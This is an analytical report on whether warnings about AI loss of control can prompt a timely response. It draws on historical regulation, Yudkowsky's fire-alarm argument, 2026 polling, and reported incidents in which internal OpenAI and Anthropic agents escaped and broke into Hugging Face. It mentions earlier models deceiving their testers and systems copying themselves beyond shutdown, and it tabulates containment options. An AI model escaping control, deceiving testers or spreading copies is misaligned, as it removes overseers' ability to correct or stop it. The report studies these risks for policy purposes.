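David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century worried mainly about the dust that cars raised from unpaved roads. Later generations understood the damage much better, but they had already built their towns around cars.

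Suppose a benefits office with 100 trained caseworkers starts using AI, and each year a fifth of the remaining caseworkers leave without being replaced. The office has 80 caseworkers after one year and 33 after five, which is roughly how long it can take to confirm a new trend in the labour share. If each caseworker can train one newcomer over two years, getting back to 100 takes two years when the office starts rebuilding after one year, and about four when it starts after five, even if nobody else leaves.

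Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because people are bad at predicting harm. A benefits office that uses AI, for example, could keep enough trained staff to work without it. That would cost money every year, and in a competitive industry, companies without such a reserve would have an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to drive gradual disempowerment.

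People do sometimes give up an entrenched technology. Manufacturers were using CFC gases in refrigerators and spray cans around the world when two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. It helped that few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. The substitute for AI would often be trained people, and there might no longer be enough of them.

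### The case that warning will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, doubts that any sign will persuade everyone in time. His October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the response rate fell to 10%.

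Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that the evidence about AI will always be open to dispute, like the smoke. Even insiders can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People who wait for certainty will act "too late to help much, in the best case", according to a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

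The essay is about the arrival of human-level AI, so it does not settle whether people would recognise an escaped system. But people did disagree about the warning signs in summer 2026. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the companies for the break-ins. He argues that language models produce plans that look plausible but don't follow human norms, and that it was "spectacularly negligent" to let software carry out those plans for days without supervision. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, treats the attack on Hugging Face as a demonstration of misalignment.

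People don't always need to agree on the cause to act, though. Newport wants companies to stop relying on such agents, and the newsletter favours slowing AI development. Either change would probably make similar break-ins less likely.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise choose a warning sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse the response. This would let them recognise a threat and decide what to do sooner. It seems better than hoping for a sign that convinces everyone by itself.

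Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a warning is useless if nobody knows what to do about it. Their example in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* is the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, monitored the hull with sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving. Eleven months later the *Titan* imploded, killing all five people aboard.

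The OceanGate example is weaker than it looks, because the company could have stopped diving without a theory of carbon fibre. A director told it in 2018 that the design was unsafe, and it fired him. An AI company can also stop using a model it doesn't understand, though it risks falling behind its competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better point about restarting, since the AI company might have no way of knowing when it was safe.

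Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about habituation. In *The Lemoine Effect*, named after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, they argue that the most easily alarmed people raise every alarm about AI too early, and that others rightly dismiss it but keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. They think earlier cases of models deceiving their testers have already had this effect on researchers. Journalists were still pursuing new break-ins in September and October 2026, so the press at least had not lost interest, but a few months is too short to rule out habituation. False alarms, such as the rumours about the November outages, could speed it up.

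### The case that warning can work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he writes in his slides that "we have work to do but we're on track". Companies have to build products around a new model, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before the model changes the economy much. If he is right, people will have many chances to notice gradual disempowerment and respond.

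The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that slow adoption offers much less protection against attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For this danger, the paper relies on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Worms spreading across the early internet caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. People responded with safer browsers and operating systems, better testing, faster security fixes and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers.

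Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about people who misuse AI, but resilience could also help against an AI that nobody controls. Fixing a security flaw keeps out escaped AI agents as well as criminals, even if nobody has recognised the threat. If the AI spread more slowly, the point of no return would also come later. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well.

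*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This matters for the timing condition because a process can start slowly and still end quickly. For example, ten calm years could be followed by a last stage that takes three weeks.

Accidents in other industries have led to regulation even after years of deadlock. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. About eight months later, Congress passed a much stricter drug law, based on a reform that had been stalled there since 1933. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created a new federal aviation agency in August 1958.

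People who hope for a warning shot expect AI regulation to happen this way. A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that moves people to act before a worse one. The Center for AI Safety reports that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation used the term for the attack on Hugging Face. But unlike a poisonous medicine, an AI system could copy itself while Congress debates. An eight-month response could be quick enough for gradual disempowerment, but it would be too late to stop a system that passed the point of no return after 20 days.

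### Public opinion before and after the break-ins

Most polls ask a question only once, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll taken about six weeks before the first disclosure, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) was more than twice as high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

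These figures do not show that fear more than doubled, because someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction may well be concerned about it without thinking it likely. Questions that pollsters have asked more than once are better evidence of how fear has changed.

| Repeated question | Before the break-ins became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
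| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about the same (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% in 2025; 52% in June 2026 | No figure yet |

The Quinnipiac question is the most useful because the university asked it a few months before the break-ins and again soon after. Pessimism rose by 11 points between Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), then barely moved. But the question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of uncontrolled AI without changing their answer.

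YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* measures that fear directly, but its figures are three years apart. Some of the rise came well before the break-ins. YouGov (2025) recorded an increase from 37% to 43% among all Americans between March and June 2025. The headlines of two YouGov pieces from the same month in 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, fit the idea that the summer had an effect.

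Concern can also fade. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. The next Pew survey will be more informative, because the latest one ended less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

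Many people want the government to act. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. In the same poll, 47% preferred slowing development and 30% preferred stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October. A survey published in June found 63%.

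This support may not have much political force. In the poll Jain reports, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues. The split between liberals and conservatives could also become an obstacle, because a sign that alarms one side would look like partisan exaggeration to the other.

### What the break-ins caused

Anthropic's search of its old tests is the best-documented effect of the break-ins, because the Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's revelations prompted the search. OpenAI's public disclosure greatly shortened the time Anthropic needed to recognise its own problem.

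On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's report, Americans held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states. The report probably did not prompt them, because a campaign of that size takes longer than two days to organise and the public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The protesters' concerns included electricity bills, noise and water use.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. The letter is mainly about AI that automates AI research, which already worried people before the summer. The break-ins may have encouraged some employees to sign, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

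Members of Congress had introduced two bills by early August. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. California's governor also brought back the "kill switch" requirement he had once vetoed. The break-ins probably revived an existing proposal, much as the poisonings did in 1937.

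Official inquiries have been limited so far. California legislators held a hearing, and the UN panel relied on what the companies and METR had already found. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The election may therefore affect how the government deals with loss of control even if few people voted with that issue in mind.

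On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The break-ins may still have influenced it, but the delay is poor evidence that public warning works. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

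On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham's warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, so the break-ins were at most part of his reason for speaking. He spoke 137 days after Hugging Face's report, and the negotiations had not yet begun.

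The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. People disagreed about what the signs meant, as Yudkowsky predicted, but companies still responded within days and legislators within weeks. An international agreement could take years. That may be fast enough for gradual disempowerment, but not for a system that doubles every three days.

### What people can still do at each stage

People have fewer options as a system gains power or as they come to depend on it, and the remaining options are more expensive. The table lists the main options and who can carry them out.

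| Stage | What could still work | Who can do it | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delay the model; require outside tests | Developers, legislatures | Vote, campaign, question candidates |
| Internal use | Restrict the model's access or shut it down | The developer; a government with legal power | Press for that power in advance |
| First copies outside | Close accounts, cancel passwords, disconnect servers | Cloud and model companies, server owners | Secure their own machines and report intrusions |
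| Wide spread | Isolate networks and data centres | Governments and network operators in many countries | Follow emergency instructions |
| Growing dependence | Keep trained staff; practise working without AI | Employers, public agencies, legislatures | Ask for drills, organise at work, vote |

Somani and colleagues similarly divide the work between companies and governments. They want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and to rehearse who gets told about an incident and when. They say governments should consider mandatory reporting and improve coordination with other countries.

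Citizens can't carry out most of these measures. They can cancel a subscription, but the model will keep running for everyone else. Even if a million people demanded a shutdown, somebody with access to the machines would have to do it. If copies were running on servers in several countries, the original developer might not be able to stop them either.

Citizens have the most influence before an emergency, because political pressure takes months to work. They could push for legal powers, shutdown procedures and trained staff to be in place before a warning came. If Congress had already passed the Frontier Act, officials could order a company to suspend a model on the day they recognised the danger. If Congress started writing such a law on that day, even the eight months it needed in 1938 would be about twelve times as long as the 20 days in the example.
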